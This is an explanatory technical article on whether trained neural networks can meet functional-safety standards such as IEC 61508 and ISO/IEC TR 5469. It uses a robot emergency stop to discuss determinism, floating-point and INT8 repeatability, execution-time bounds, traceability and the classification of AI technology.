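# Determinism and explainability as requirements for neural networks in functional-safety systems

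## What must an independent safety assessor be convinced of?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Unlike a fence around a machine, a sensor that cuts the machine's power when someone comes too close protects people only if the sensor, the logic and the power switch all work at the right moment. The basic standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, published in seven parts by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The edition in force is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Committees for railways, road vehicles and other sectors have built their own standards on this general one.

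Functional-safety engineers analyse one safety function at a time. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. For example, for a factory robot arm with a marked zone around it, the hazardous event is the moving arm striking a person, the safe state is a stationary arm, and the safety function is an emergency stop that trips when a person enters the zone.

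### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, for the reliability of a safety function. Developers derive the level for each function from an analysis of the hazards and risks, since the standard does not fix it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights at a junction as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

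Each level has a target failure figure, and how it is measured depends on how often the function has to act. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, sets the threshold at once a year. A function that has to act no more than once a year is in low demand mode, and its figure is the probability that it fails dangerously when called on. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the figure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the bands as follows.

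| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A developer may not claim a failure measure below the bottom of the SIL 4 band for a single system, because the IEC considers that relatively complex equipment cannot currently do better.

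People walk into the robot's zone far more often than once a year, so the right-hand column applies. If the risk analysis assigns SIL 3 to the stop function, that function may fail dangerously at most once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. A human with a stop button is far less reliable. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

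### Random and systematic failures

Hardware fails at random, so nobody can predict when a relay contact will weld shut or a diode in a sensor will fail. But with enough identical parts in service, engineers can count such failures and calculate a rate. They then reduce the rate with better components, a second channel that takes over from the first, and diagnostics and regular tests that find failed parts before they are needed.

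A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the process or the documentation removes it. If a programmer types 0.12 metres where the specification has 1.2, every copy of the program contains the error and lets the arm run on while a person approaches. A second channel with the same program gives no protection, because it fails at the same moment as the first. Before programmable systems, safety engineers worried mainly about random hardware failures. Their attention moved to systematic failures as software took over safety functions, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

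Software is not normally given a failure rate because it does not wear out. Whether a program fails depends on which faults remain in it and how often inputs trigger them. Developers don't know which faults remain, since they would have corrected any they knew about. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, and instead allows developers who meet all the requirements of the standard to claim that the safety function achieves its target figure.

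A SIL 3 claim for software rests on the rigour of its development, with no measured failure rate behind it. This is a large concession, and the whole argument about neural networks depends on it. The requirements come from industrial experience and judgement. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that tables in the standard prescribe measures for each step of development according to the SIL, but that the safety standards contain no metric for how effective those measures are. The profession can fall back on decades of practice with ordinary software, but it has very little with trained networks.

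### What the assessor examines

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) hosts a working group of British assessors. Its *Independent Safety Assurance (ISA) and the Independent Safety Assurance (ISA) Working Group* describes the assessor's task as judging whether the safety requirements are right for the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. The assessor must be separate from everyone who designs, develops or operates the system.

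How independent the assessor must be from the developer depends on the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's grades, which run from an independent person through an independent department to an independent organisation. A firm can use its own specialists as the "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the main development, according to IEC guidance quoted in Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*. In some industries the developer must bring in an assessor; SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that does this work, gives the railways as an example.

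The robot stop shows what the assessor looks at. In the conventional version, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds from detection to standstill and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The engineers add 0.4 metres for reach and measurement error, and set the program to cut the power when the distance falls below 1.2 metres or the scanner reports a fault.

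Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, sort the aims of conventional certification into three, and the little program can satisfy all of them:

- The specification has to be valid. Here the assessor reviews the hazard analysis, the assumed walking speed and the measured stopping time.
- The implementation has to be understandable, which developers show through traceability, a documented link from each safety requirement to the design element that fulfils it and the test that checks it, and back. The requirement to stop the arm in time leads to one comparison and one constant, and the constant leads back to the sum above.
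- The implementation has to be correct, which developers show by testing against a coverage criterion. A common one is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: a clear zone with a healthy scanner, a person at one metre with a healthy scanner, and a clear zone with a faulty scanner.

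Developers in many industries gather this material into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The draft next edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) names the safety case as a way to show conformity, with arguments that should be clear, comprehensive and defensible. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, that edition should appear early in 2027.

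An assessor works largely from other people's records, so the verdict can be no better than those records. If the 0.5 seconds came from a test with an empty gripper, and the arm needs 0.9 seconds to stop under full load, a person walks 1.44 metres in that time and reaches the arm while it is still moving. Every link in the traceability record would still hold and all three tests would still pass, because they check the program against the wrong constant. Field failure statistics might eventually expose a bad assumption about hardware, but there are no such statistics for a software claim. IEC therefore requires documentation to be accurate as well as easy for its users to understand, and a document can meet the second requirement without meeting the first.

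### The same stop as a trained network

The laser scanner stops the arm for pallets as well as people. To reduce lost production, a manufacturer might replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network that distinguishes people from pallets.

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products together with an offset, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

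*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In this example, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer produces a score for "person in the zone". The system cuts the power if that score exceeds a set value. In most networks, engineers set the parameters (the weights and offsets) by training the network. They collect images, label each one "person" or "no person", and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Running the trained network on new camera images is called inference.

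Even a small network that takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels into a first layer of 100 units needs a million weights for that layer alone. No individual weight corresponds to the 1.2 metres.

All three certification aims then become hard to meet. Nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like, so part of the specification is implicit in the training images. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what a system should do and what its specification covers, and lists fitting so many parameters to data as one of the causes. Traceability suffers because the requirement to stop for people can be traced only to all the weights at once. Cheng and colleagues point out that the coverage criterion also stops being informative. If *f* is a smooth curve, the network contains no branches and a single test satisfies MC/DC. If *f* is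 the common function that replaces negative sums with zero, every unit is a branch, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, reaching about 10³⁰ for one hundred units.

Using a neural network also changes maintenance. If the factory speeds up the arm, engineers recalculate one constant in the conventional program and repeat a few tests. A network that learned its safe distances from examples has no such constant, so engineers usually select or reweight the training data, retrain the network and review the safety evidence again.

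The network may well miss fewer people than the scanner, but the developer has no accepted way of showing that. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) likewise states that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system operates deterministically and is safe across all its functions, and that AI leaves a gap that needs alternative arguments. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance, notes that neither IEC 61508 nor the two main standards for machine controls contain specific requirements for AI.

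Practitioners have tried applying the existing standards to a case very close to this one. Audrey Canning, who convened the IEC team for the software part of the standard, presented the trial to British assessors in the ISA Working Group's *Functional Safety and AI* (2020). The trial covered three applications, including a robot protection function that controls speed and the separation between human and machine. The team found this function partially justifiable against conventional standards and a car application hard to justify. Canning also reported some consensus among safety practitioners at the time that complex AI did not belong directly in a safety function. The 2025 IEC draft is more permissive, covering AI techniques that can meet the existing requirements and, with additional requirements from a companion document, some that fall short of them.

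### Explainability, transparency and the two candidate requirements

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, distinguishes explainability from transparency. Both terms recur in proposals for closing the gap, and people often use them interchangeably. Explainability is the property of expressing the important factors behind an AI system's result in a way people can understand. Transparency means that the relevant stakeholders can obtain appropriate information about the system's internal processes.

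A learned model can be transparent without being explained, and explained without being transparent. A manufacturer who gives the assessor all million weights has made the robot stop highly transparent but has not explained its decisions. A display that highlights the part of the picture that raised the score offers an explanation, though it may reveal no weights. The distinction hardly matters in ordinary software, because an engineer can trace through the code to find out how and why the program reached a decision. Assessors should also take seriously the technical report's warning, in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, that a system may give clear and coherent information about its decision-making that is nevertheless inaccurate or incomplete.

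One candidate requirement is a strict form of determinism. The same input under the same conditions must always give the same output, and engineers must be able to trace every parameter's value to a requirement or to validated engineering knowledge, as they can with the 1.2 metres. A trained network with frozen weights can often meet the first condition, so the main difficulty is justifying the parameters. The alternative requirement is explainability. Developers train the network in the usual way, use a separate method to explain why it stopped the arm or let it run, and then must show that the explanation accurately describes the network. A developer who satisfies neither requirement might still make a case based on tests, mathematical proofs and a separate monitor that can stop the arm whatever score the network produces.

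## In what sense is a trained neural network deterministic?

Engineers use the word "deterministic" for at least four properties, and a trained network can have some of them without the others. For the robot stop with a camera, they are:

- Repeatable inference: the same image, weights and execution conditions always give the same score.
- Bounded execution time: the score always arrives within a known time.
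- Reproducible training: a second training run on the same images gives the same weights.
- Predictability: an engineer can say in advance what the network will do, including on images that nobody has tested.

The laser-scanner program needs no training and has the other three properties almost automatically, because it makes one comparison with one constant.

### Repeatable inference and the order of additions

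No step in a network's formula is random. With frozen weights and exact arithmetic, the same image would always give the same score. But computers mostly run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Double precision keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the order of additions can change the result:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

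Near 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart. The computer therefore rounds −10²⁰ + 1 back to −10²⁰, and the 1 disappears.

Sums inside a network are far less extreme. Each first-layer unit in the example network adds 10,000 products, mostly of similar size. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a million random numbers in different orders gave totals that differed by less than 10⁻¹². Networks usually run at lower precision, where the differences are larger.

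Parallel hardware can change the order in which numbers are added from one run to the next. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many threads. In one common method, each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different totals. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten totals were identical.

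Timing is one cause of varying outputs, and another is that inference software chooses among different low-level routines, known as kernels, depending on the hardware and on how many inputs it processes together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that traced the varying answers of language models mainly to this grouping of inputs, or batching. The paper reports that kernels that ignore the batch size reduced throughput by about 61.5% at first and 34% after further work. A safety camera that always processes one frame at a time avoids variation from batching. Mathematical functions are another cause, since different platforms may round the exponential function differently, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out.

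These differences rarely change a decision. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran the same network on the same processor and changed only the software component that executes the layers. The floating-point output changed on all 1,000 test images, but no image got a different label. The robot stop, however, compares a score with a threshold, so if the threshold is 0.5, the arm stops at 0.50001 but keeps running at 0.49999. A thousand images without a changed label are weak evidence against an event that may happen only once in ten million hours.

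Fixing the order of additions solves the problem, but its effect on speed varies widely. In tests by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, the best fixed-order sum was less than 5% slower than the fastest alternative on two GPU models and was the fastest method on a third. But the deterministic version of one operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, took 161 microseconds instead of 13. The researchers also tested a chip from the manufacturer Groq that schedules every operation in advance. It was repeatable and much faster, though several of the researchers worked for a Groq company.

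Floating-point arithmetic can give identical results on different machines if one program controls every rounding step. The inference program in *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) performs floating-point operations in software and produced bit-equivalent predictions on an 8-bit and a 16-bit microcontroller.

### Integer arithmetic

Another remedy is to replace floating-point numbers with integers, a conversion called quantisation. In the common INT8 format, each weight and each input is an 8-bit integer with a scale factor that relates it to the original value. The processor adds the products in a 32-bit integer. Integer addition is exact, so the order of addition does not affect the result unless the total overflows. The program must then rescale the sum and round it to eight bits for the next layer, and kernels can differ in how they do this.

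Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran two production-size image networks in INT8 on two types of ARM processor. Timing measurements confirmed that the processors used different kernels, but the outputs were byte-identical for all 500 images tested on each network. The researchers do not expect this to hold on x86 processors, because one x86 instruction limits intermediate sums to 16 bits.

*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) found that the same INT8 model, with the same scale factors, can label an image differently on different processors. Two processors with the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000 images, but four pairs with different kernels, including a pair of ARM processors, agreed on only 958 to 965. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the label changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the disagreement. The floating-point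 version gave matching labels on every pair tested.

The two studies can both be right if repeatability depends on the rescaling and rounding step, which two kernels may or may not share. For GPU kernels, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes restricting the scale factors to powers of two, which turns rescaling into a shift of binary digits. When Shin tried this between an x86 and an ARM processor, the number of images on which they agreed fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on the rounding. A developer who relies on integer arithmetic for repeatability therefore has to check it on the exact combination of hardware and software that will go into the product.

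This matters most for systems with two channels. Designers often use a different processor in each channel so that one hardware design error cannot disable both. With INT8 networks, the channels can then disagree even when neither is faulty. If the robot's camera delivered ten frames a second and the channels disagreed on 4% of them, a comparator that required identical labels would stop the arm every two or three seconds. Shin's network sorted images into 1,000 classes. A person detector with two labels would probably produce fewer disagreements, but its designers would still have to decide how many to tolerate.

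Hardware faults can also make a network produce different outputs for the same input. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that chips with large buffer memories are vulnerable to transient errors, such as a flipped bit in a stored number. The conventional remedies, error-correcting codes or running three copies and taking a majority vote, work for networks as they do for other software.

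### Bounded execution time

A correct output that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image network on the main processor of a small embedded computer while other programs competed for processor time and memory. The outputs did not change across 30,000 inferences, but the average inference time rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and the slowest one percent took 165 milliseconds or more. The deadline was 100 milliseconds. The slowest one percent missed it even with the processor at a quarter of full load.

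In the robot cell, a delay of 150 milliseconds beyond what the engineers measured lets a person walk another 0.24 metres, more than half of the 0.4 metres they had added for reach and measurement error. The same network on the computer's GPU stayed below 11 milliseconds on average under the same load. Swami notes that the GPU version also used different software and lower precision, so the hardware alone may not explain the difference.

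Engineers calculate a bound on the worst-case execution time because measurements may miss the slowest run. A tool analyzes the compiled program using a model of the processor and its memory, and adds up the longest time each step could take. Most image networks suit this method well because they perform the same number of multiplications and additions for every image.

The hardware is harder to make deterministic than the code. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports GPU code without any branches or variable loops, so that only the hardware could make its running time vary, yet ten runs of the complete network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds. The paper concluded that nobody outside NVIDIA could guarantee a worst-case running time for the company's GPUs, because their internal workings are not public. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance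 safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason: the designers of inference software and accelerators optimise for average speed, which makes worst-case speed worse.

Purpose-built inference software avoids much of this by giving up speed. ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, translates a trained network into plain C code, layer by layer, for aircraft systems. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends it to multi-core processors, with a schedule that assigns every layer to a core before the program runs. For an image network, the calculated upper bound on execution time fell 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. The team calculated this bound for a simpler processor than the one they ran the code on, because their analysis tool does not support the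 latter. They also left interference between cores out of the analysis and added a safety margin to cover it. On the real processor, one layer took far longer than usual in one of ten runs, so an assessor would want to know how the team chose that margin.

Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues (2025), in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, went further by using Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis. Their network removes noise from speech, which is not a safety function. The calculated bound was 64.4 million cycles and the measured time was 28.6 million, or about 0.8 and 0.36 seconds at the processor's 80 megahertz. An emergency stop has to use the bound, so engineers would have to allow for a person walking 1.3 metres during inference alone, instead of 0.6. Even a bound too loose to be practical is valid, but a looser bound requires more floor space.

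Running several networks on one GPU makes timing even harder to predict, but safety engineers have a reason to do it, since a vote among different networks can outweigh one network's mistake. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares ways of dividing a GPU. On a data-centre GPU, hardware partitions separate both the computing units and the memory, and they isolated the processes well. The small embedded GPUs that a robot might use have no such partitions, and the software alternative reserves computing units but leaves the memory shared. Nesti and colleagues avoid relying on the network's timing. They run the network in one isolated part of the computer and put a monitor and a simple backup controller in another, which runs an operating system with real-time guarantees.

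### Reproducible training

Training is much harder to repeat than inference. The training program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the images, and developers can control both by fixing the random-number generator's seed. Differences in the order of additions remain, and their effects accumulate because each weight update builds on the previous one.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times from identical inputs, with one non-deterministic addition routine as the only source of variation. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, although all the networks fitted the training data about equally well. Using deterministic routines for both training and inference eliminated the variation, but training then took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. They also found PyTorch's documentation of its deterministic options unreliable. It listed a deterministic version of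 one operation, but requesting that version stopped the program with an error.

The installed robot stop does not depend on reproducible training, because its weights are frozen. But if a developer can rebuild the exact weights from the archived images and settings, the assessor knows that the records describe the network in the product. Reproducible training also lets the developer correct a wrong label, retrain, and attribute the change in behaviour to that label. It does not justify the values of the weights, since a reproducible process can also reproduce bad values.

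### Predictability on untested inputs

The single constant of 1.2 metres lets an engineer predict how the laser-scanner program will respond to any distance, but no such summary exists for the camera network. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, and a test can cover only a tiny fraction of these. Forsberg and colleagues, some of whom worked for the aircraft manufacturer Saab, accept that a frozen network gives the same output for the same input. But they conclude that engineers can describe its function only statistically, because neither training nor testing can cover the input space and real signals always contain some distortion.

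ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, similarly notes that AI models are often deterministic but their outputs seem probabilistic. In the robot stop example, even when a person stands still at the edge of the zone, flickering light and sensor noise make each camera image slightly different. The score might be 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next. Each score follows exactly from its image, but the network seems random to an observer who cannot tell the two images apart. Likewise, if the network misses three people in 1,000 test images, "0.3%" describes how often difficult images appeared in that test, not the network's chance of missing any given person.

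Mathematical proofs can extend predictability from a tested image to all images close to it. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that such proofs typically assume exact real numbers, whereas the installed network rounds at every step. A proof may therefore not hold for the installed network.

### Predictable in a statistical sense

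Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that functional safety requires a predictable system. In their view, an AI system can meet this requirement if it is predictable "in a statistical sense", so an assessor might accept a known error rate even if nobody can predict every output. They say the developer should then set aside part of the allowance for random dangerous failures to cover the algorithm's mistakes.

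Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. Suppose it is dangerous to mistake a left object for a right one. If the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, and the classifier chooses "right" above a threshold *z*, the probability of a dangerous mistake is

*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*)

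where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The developers have to estimate *m* and *σ* from a sample, so they use the pessimistic end of a confidence interval for each. Each interval has a probability *γ* of missing the true value, which brings the total to *α* + 2*γ*.

A SIL 1 function in low demand mode may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe assign half of this, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the algorithm, for example with *α* = 0.025 and *γ* = 0.0125. The threshold then lies about two standard deviations from the mean. With the same split at SIL 4, *α* would be 0.000025 and the threshold would lie about four standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains almost no data. The result would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call their example academic. The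 example also has only one measurement, while a camera image has thousands.

Their proposal also conflicts with how the standards treat software. A missed person is a systematic failure, because its cause lies in the weights. Two independent hardware channels that each fail one time in twenty fail together one time in 400, but two copies of a network with the same error rate miss the same people. An engineer who entered the network's error rate into a hardware calculation would therefore get a far too optimistic figure.

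Braband and Schäbe have a good reason to want a failure rate for neural networks. In ordinary software, where the remaining faults are unknown, rigorous development can stand in for a failure rate. But developers usually release a network knowing that it fails on some of their test images, and they cannot call those errors negligible without measuring how often they occur. TR 5469 describes extending statistical assumptions from hardware to the operating environment as relatively novel but relevant to AI. The most defensible reading is that a network's errors have systematic causes and that inputs trigger them at a rate developers can estimate. That rate holds only while the inputs resemble those in the test. If a factory changes its lighting or its workers' overalls, the rate may change even though every weight stays the same.

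Repeating the same test does not help a developer show that a network's error rate is low enough. If a perfectly repeatable network gives an image of a crouching worker in grey overalls a score of 0.31, well below the detection threshold, it will give that image the same score a million times in a row, on every robot the manufacturer has sold. Shin found a fault in practice that looked equally stable. A Qualcomm chip ignored the scale factors supplied with an INT8 model, and the model's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, but the software compiled and ran without reporting any error.

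Repeatability is still useful because it lets investigators replay an accident and lets test results apply to the installed product. But repeatability alone gives an assessor no reason to believe that the robot will stop for the next person who walks in.

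## Why do safety standards treat hand-set and learned parameters differently?

An assessor needs repeatable behaviour and a reason to trust a network's parameter values. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes what can justify that trust. It distinguishes the parameters from the AI model, which is the general formula, such as a weighted sum or a neural network with a certain number of layers.

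An untrained model contains little information about its task. The same network could be trained to detect people or ripe tomatoes, much as a compiler can process any program. Developers can therefore use the methods IEC 61508 already requires to show that the model's code works correctly. But whether the arm stops for people depends on the trained weights, which need their own justification.

### Three origins of a parameter

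In the simplest case, engineers set the parameters themselves, as they did with the 1.2 metres in the laser-scanner program. The values reflect what the engineers know about the application, and the ordinary safety life cycle already includes checks on that knowledge. TR 5469 describes setting parameters by hand as feasible for simple models such as linear functions and sets of logical rules.

An algorithm can also derive the parameters from data, and engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the robot arm takes longer to stop with a heavy load. Engineers measure a few hundred stops and let a program fit a straight line to the results:

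*t* = 0.5 + 0.02*m*

where *t* is the stopping time in seconds and *m* the load in kilograms. A person still walks at 1.6 metres per second and the engineers still add 0.4 metres, so the arm must stop when someone comes closer than

*d* = 1.6*t* + 0.4 = 1.2 + 0.032*m*

metres, or 1.84 metres for a load of 20 kilograms. Nobody chose the 0.02, but an engineer can check it. If the brakes apply a constant force of 100 newtons to an arm moving at 2 metres per second, mechanics predicts that each extra kilogram adds 2/100 = 0.02 seconds. The engineer can also see when the formula would fail, for example if worn brakes apply less force.

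TR 5469 lets developers treat a model with learned parameters like one with hand-set parameters if validated engineering knowledge supports the values. Engineers may also extract a relationship from learned parameters, add it to their profession's knowledge, and build later systems on it.

In the remaining case, a model's learned parameters are too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify. This is common with neural networks, whose internal representations need not resemble human reasoning. TR 5469 says such models need different ways of assessing risk reduction, and calls this a major challenge.

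The distinction depends on whether anyone can check a value, so learning a value from data does not by itself disqualify it. Using a simple type of model does not guarantee that people can check it, either. TR 5469 notes that decision trees, despite their reputation for being easy to inspect, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

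- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would close the gap.

A component is Class I if its parameters are set by hand or are learned and verified. If nobody can understand its parameters, it is Class II or Class III, depending on whether other evidence can make up for the missing understanding. A single product can contain components of different classes. For example, the library that multiplies the weights may be Class I, while the trained network that uses it is Class II or III.

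The boundary between Classes II and III depends on which methods exist, so it can move. It is also vague because the classification table has no column for the SIL, although a method that reduces risk enough for SIL 1 may fall far short for SIL 3.

A separate scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function. Applied to the robot cell, it could look like this:

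| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A camera network cuts the power |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | An AI tool writes the stop program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool writes a fault display |
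| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network steers the arm around people, so the stop trips less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on a separate computer counts pallets |

Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Existing standards also cover every class at level D, because the safety argument at that level depends on the separation, not on the AI. At the other levels, Class II technology needs suitable additional requirements, and Class III technology has no known route. Only level D allows a model to keep learning in operation.

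The classification puts all three versions of the robot stop at level A1 because each cuts the power without human approval.

- A laser scanner with a fixed limit of 1.2 metres is Class I, though few engineers would call it AI at all.
- A laser scanner with the fitted formula is Class I once engineers have verified the 0.02.
- A camera network with a million unexplained weights is Class II if the developer can assemble enough other evidence, and otherwise Class III.

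The manufacturer could also lower the network's usage level. If the laser scanner remains the emergency stop and the camera network only slows the arm early, the network is at level C, where its failure must not be critical to the acceptable level of risk. But the scanner would still stop the arm for pallets.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, disputes the underlying picture of an AI system as a store of knowledge queried by a conventional algorithm. He considers adaptive control, in which a network adjusts the commands of a control system. Such a network is itself the controller, he argues, so engineers cannot divide it into those two parts. His examples include a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, partly to see whether a pilot could keep normal control after the aircraft lost some control surfaces.

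The wording he quotes differs from the published text, which separates a model from its parameters. That separation fits a controller with frozen weights. His objection is stronger for a controller that keeps learning in operation, but the classification excludes such controllers from levels A1 to C, so it doesn't help their developers.

### Why learned weights escape the usual checks

The training images and the loss function take the place of a written specification, which leaves no individual statements to trace or verify. The loss function is a formula that measures how far each output is from its label. If no training image shows a person in a wheelchair, the assessor cannot tell from the images whether the developers ruled out wheelchairs in the robot zone or forgot them.

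The second difficulty is that retraining a network to address one risk can affect how it handles others. Safety engineers usually give each identified risk its own countermeasure and keep the countermeasures independent so that they can test each one separately. If the laser scanner can fail, they add a condition that stops the arm on a scanner fault and leave the distance limit unchanged. If the camera network misses crouching workers, the developers might add 500 images of crouching workers and retrain. Training can change every weight, so the new network may find crouching workers but miss people carrying boxes. TR 5469 warns that developers cannot be certain of the effect of added data or test it separately for each risk.

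Testing is also less informative for learned networks. Engineers normally design some tests from the requirements and others from the program's structure, and in ordinary software that structure partly matches the requirements. The laser-scanner program has one condition for distance and one for scanner faults, as its requirement does, so a test that exercises either condition also checks part of the requirement. In the camera network, no known group of units corresponds to "crouching" or "carrying a box", so a test that activates every unit may still leave out a dangerous situation.

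These problems affect traceability. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a trace as often just a comment above a piece of code with the number of the requirement it fulfils. Writing the comment makes an engineer think about why the code is there. Code with no trace to a requirement may be unnecessary or may introduce unwanted behaviour, and a requirement with no code probably means someone forgot to implement it.

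General requirements are often too imprecise to code from, so engineers first refine them into low-level requirements. The aircraft software standard DO-178C defines these as detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally cannot write such requirements for the tasks they give to neural networks. If engineers could break "recognise a person" into low-level requirements, they could program each part by hand and would not need a network. In computer vision, engineers worked on such decompositions for decades before networks outperformed the hand-written programs.

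If this argument is right, traceability is missing more because of the task than the network, and better training would not restore it. The argument is convincing for recognising people in images, but it does not apply when engineers already know the formula and use a network only to calculate it.

TR 5469 says that smaller networks are easier to interpret, but that even these have too many parameters for people to understand how each parameter contributes to meeting a requirement. Cutting the first layer of the robot's network from 100 units to ten, for example, still leaves 100,000 weights in that layer. TR 5469 suggests dividing a network into modules as a pragmatic way to improve traceability.

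Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the data instead, with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings replacing low-level requirements, because the training software needs only these to produce the weights. Developers also write a "domain coverage model" that divides the general requirement into cases. For the robot stop, the cases might be people who are standing, crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden by a pallet. Each image then traces to a case, and a case without images reveals a gap, much as a requirement without code does.

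This restores the link between the requirement and the images. However, the developer can link the images to the weights only by recording which version of the data produced which weights, which does not justify any individual weight. Tests against low-level requirements disappear, and Aravantinos and Diehl do not expect a network to pass all the remaining tests.

### Techniques that work for the code but not for the weights

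The software part of IEC 61508 contains tables of recommended development techniques. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through these tables and considers how each technique applies to AI. It often distinguishes between code that is independent of the application, such as a mathematical library, and the model itself. Some of the results are:

| Technique | Code that runs the network | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
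| Coding standards and restricted programming languages | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Static analysis, such as tracing the flow of data | Applicable | Less informative |
| Full structural test coverage | Applicable | Less informative, and the possible inputs are hard to cover |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |
| Limits on module size | Applicable | Must count units, connections or layers instead of lines |
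| Analysis of worst-case execution time | Applicable | Applicable |

An assessor can learn little from a neural network's code about what the network will do. In the first layer of the robot's network, for example, a short loop multiplies 10,000 brightness values by their weights and adds up the products for each of the 100 units. An assessor can check these few lines against a coding standard, test every branch and calculate how long they take to run. The code would pass the same checks if all million weights were zero, even though the network would then give every image the same score.

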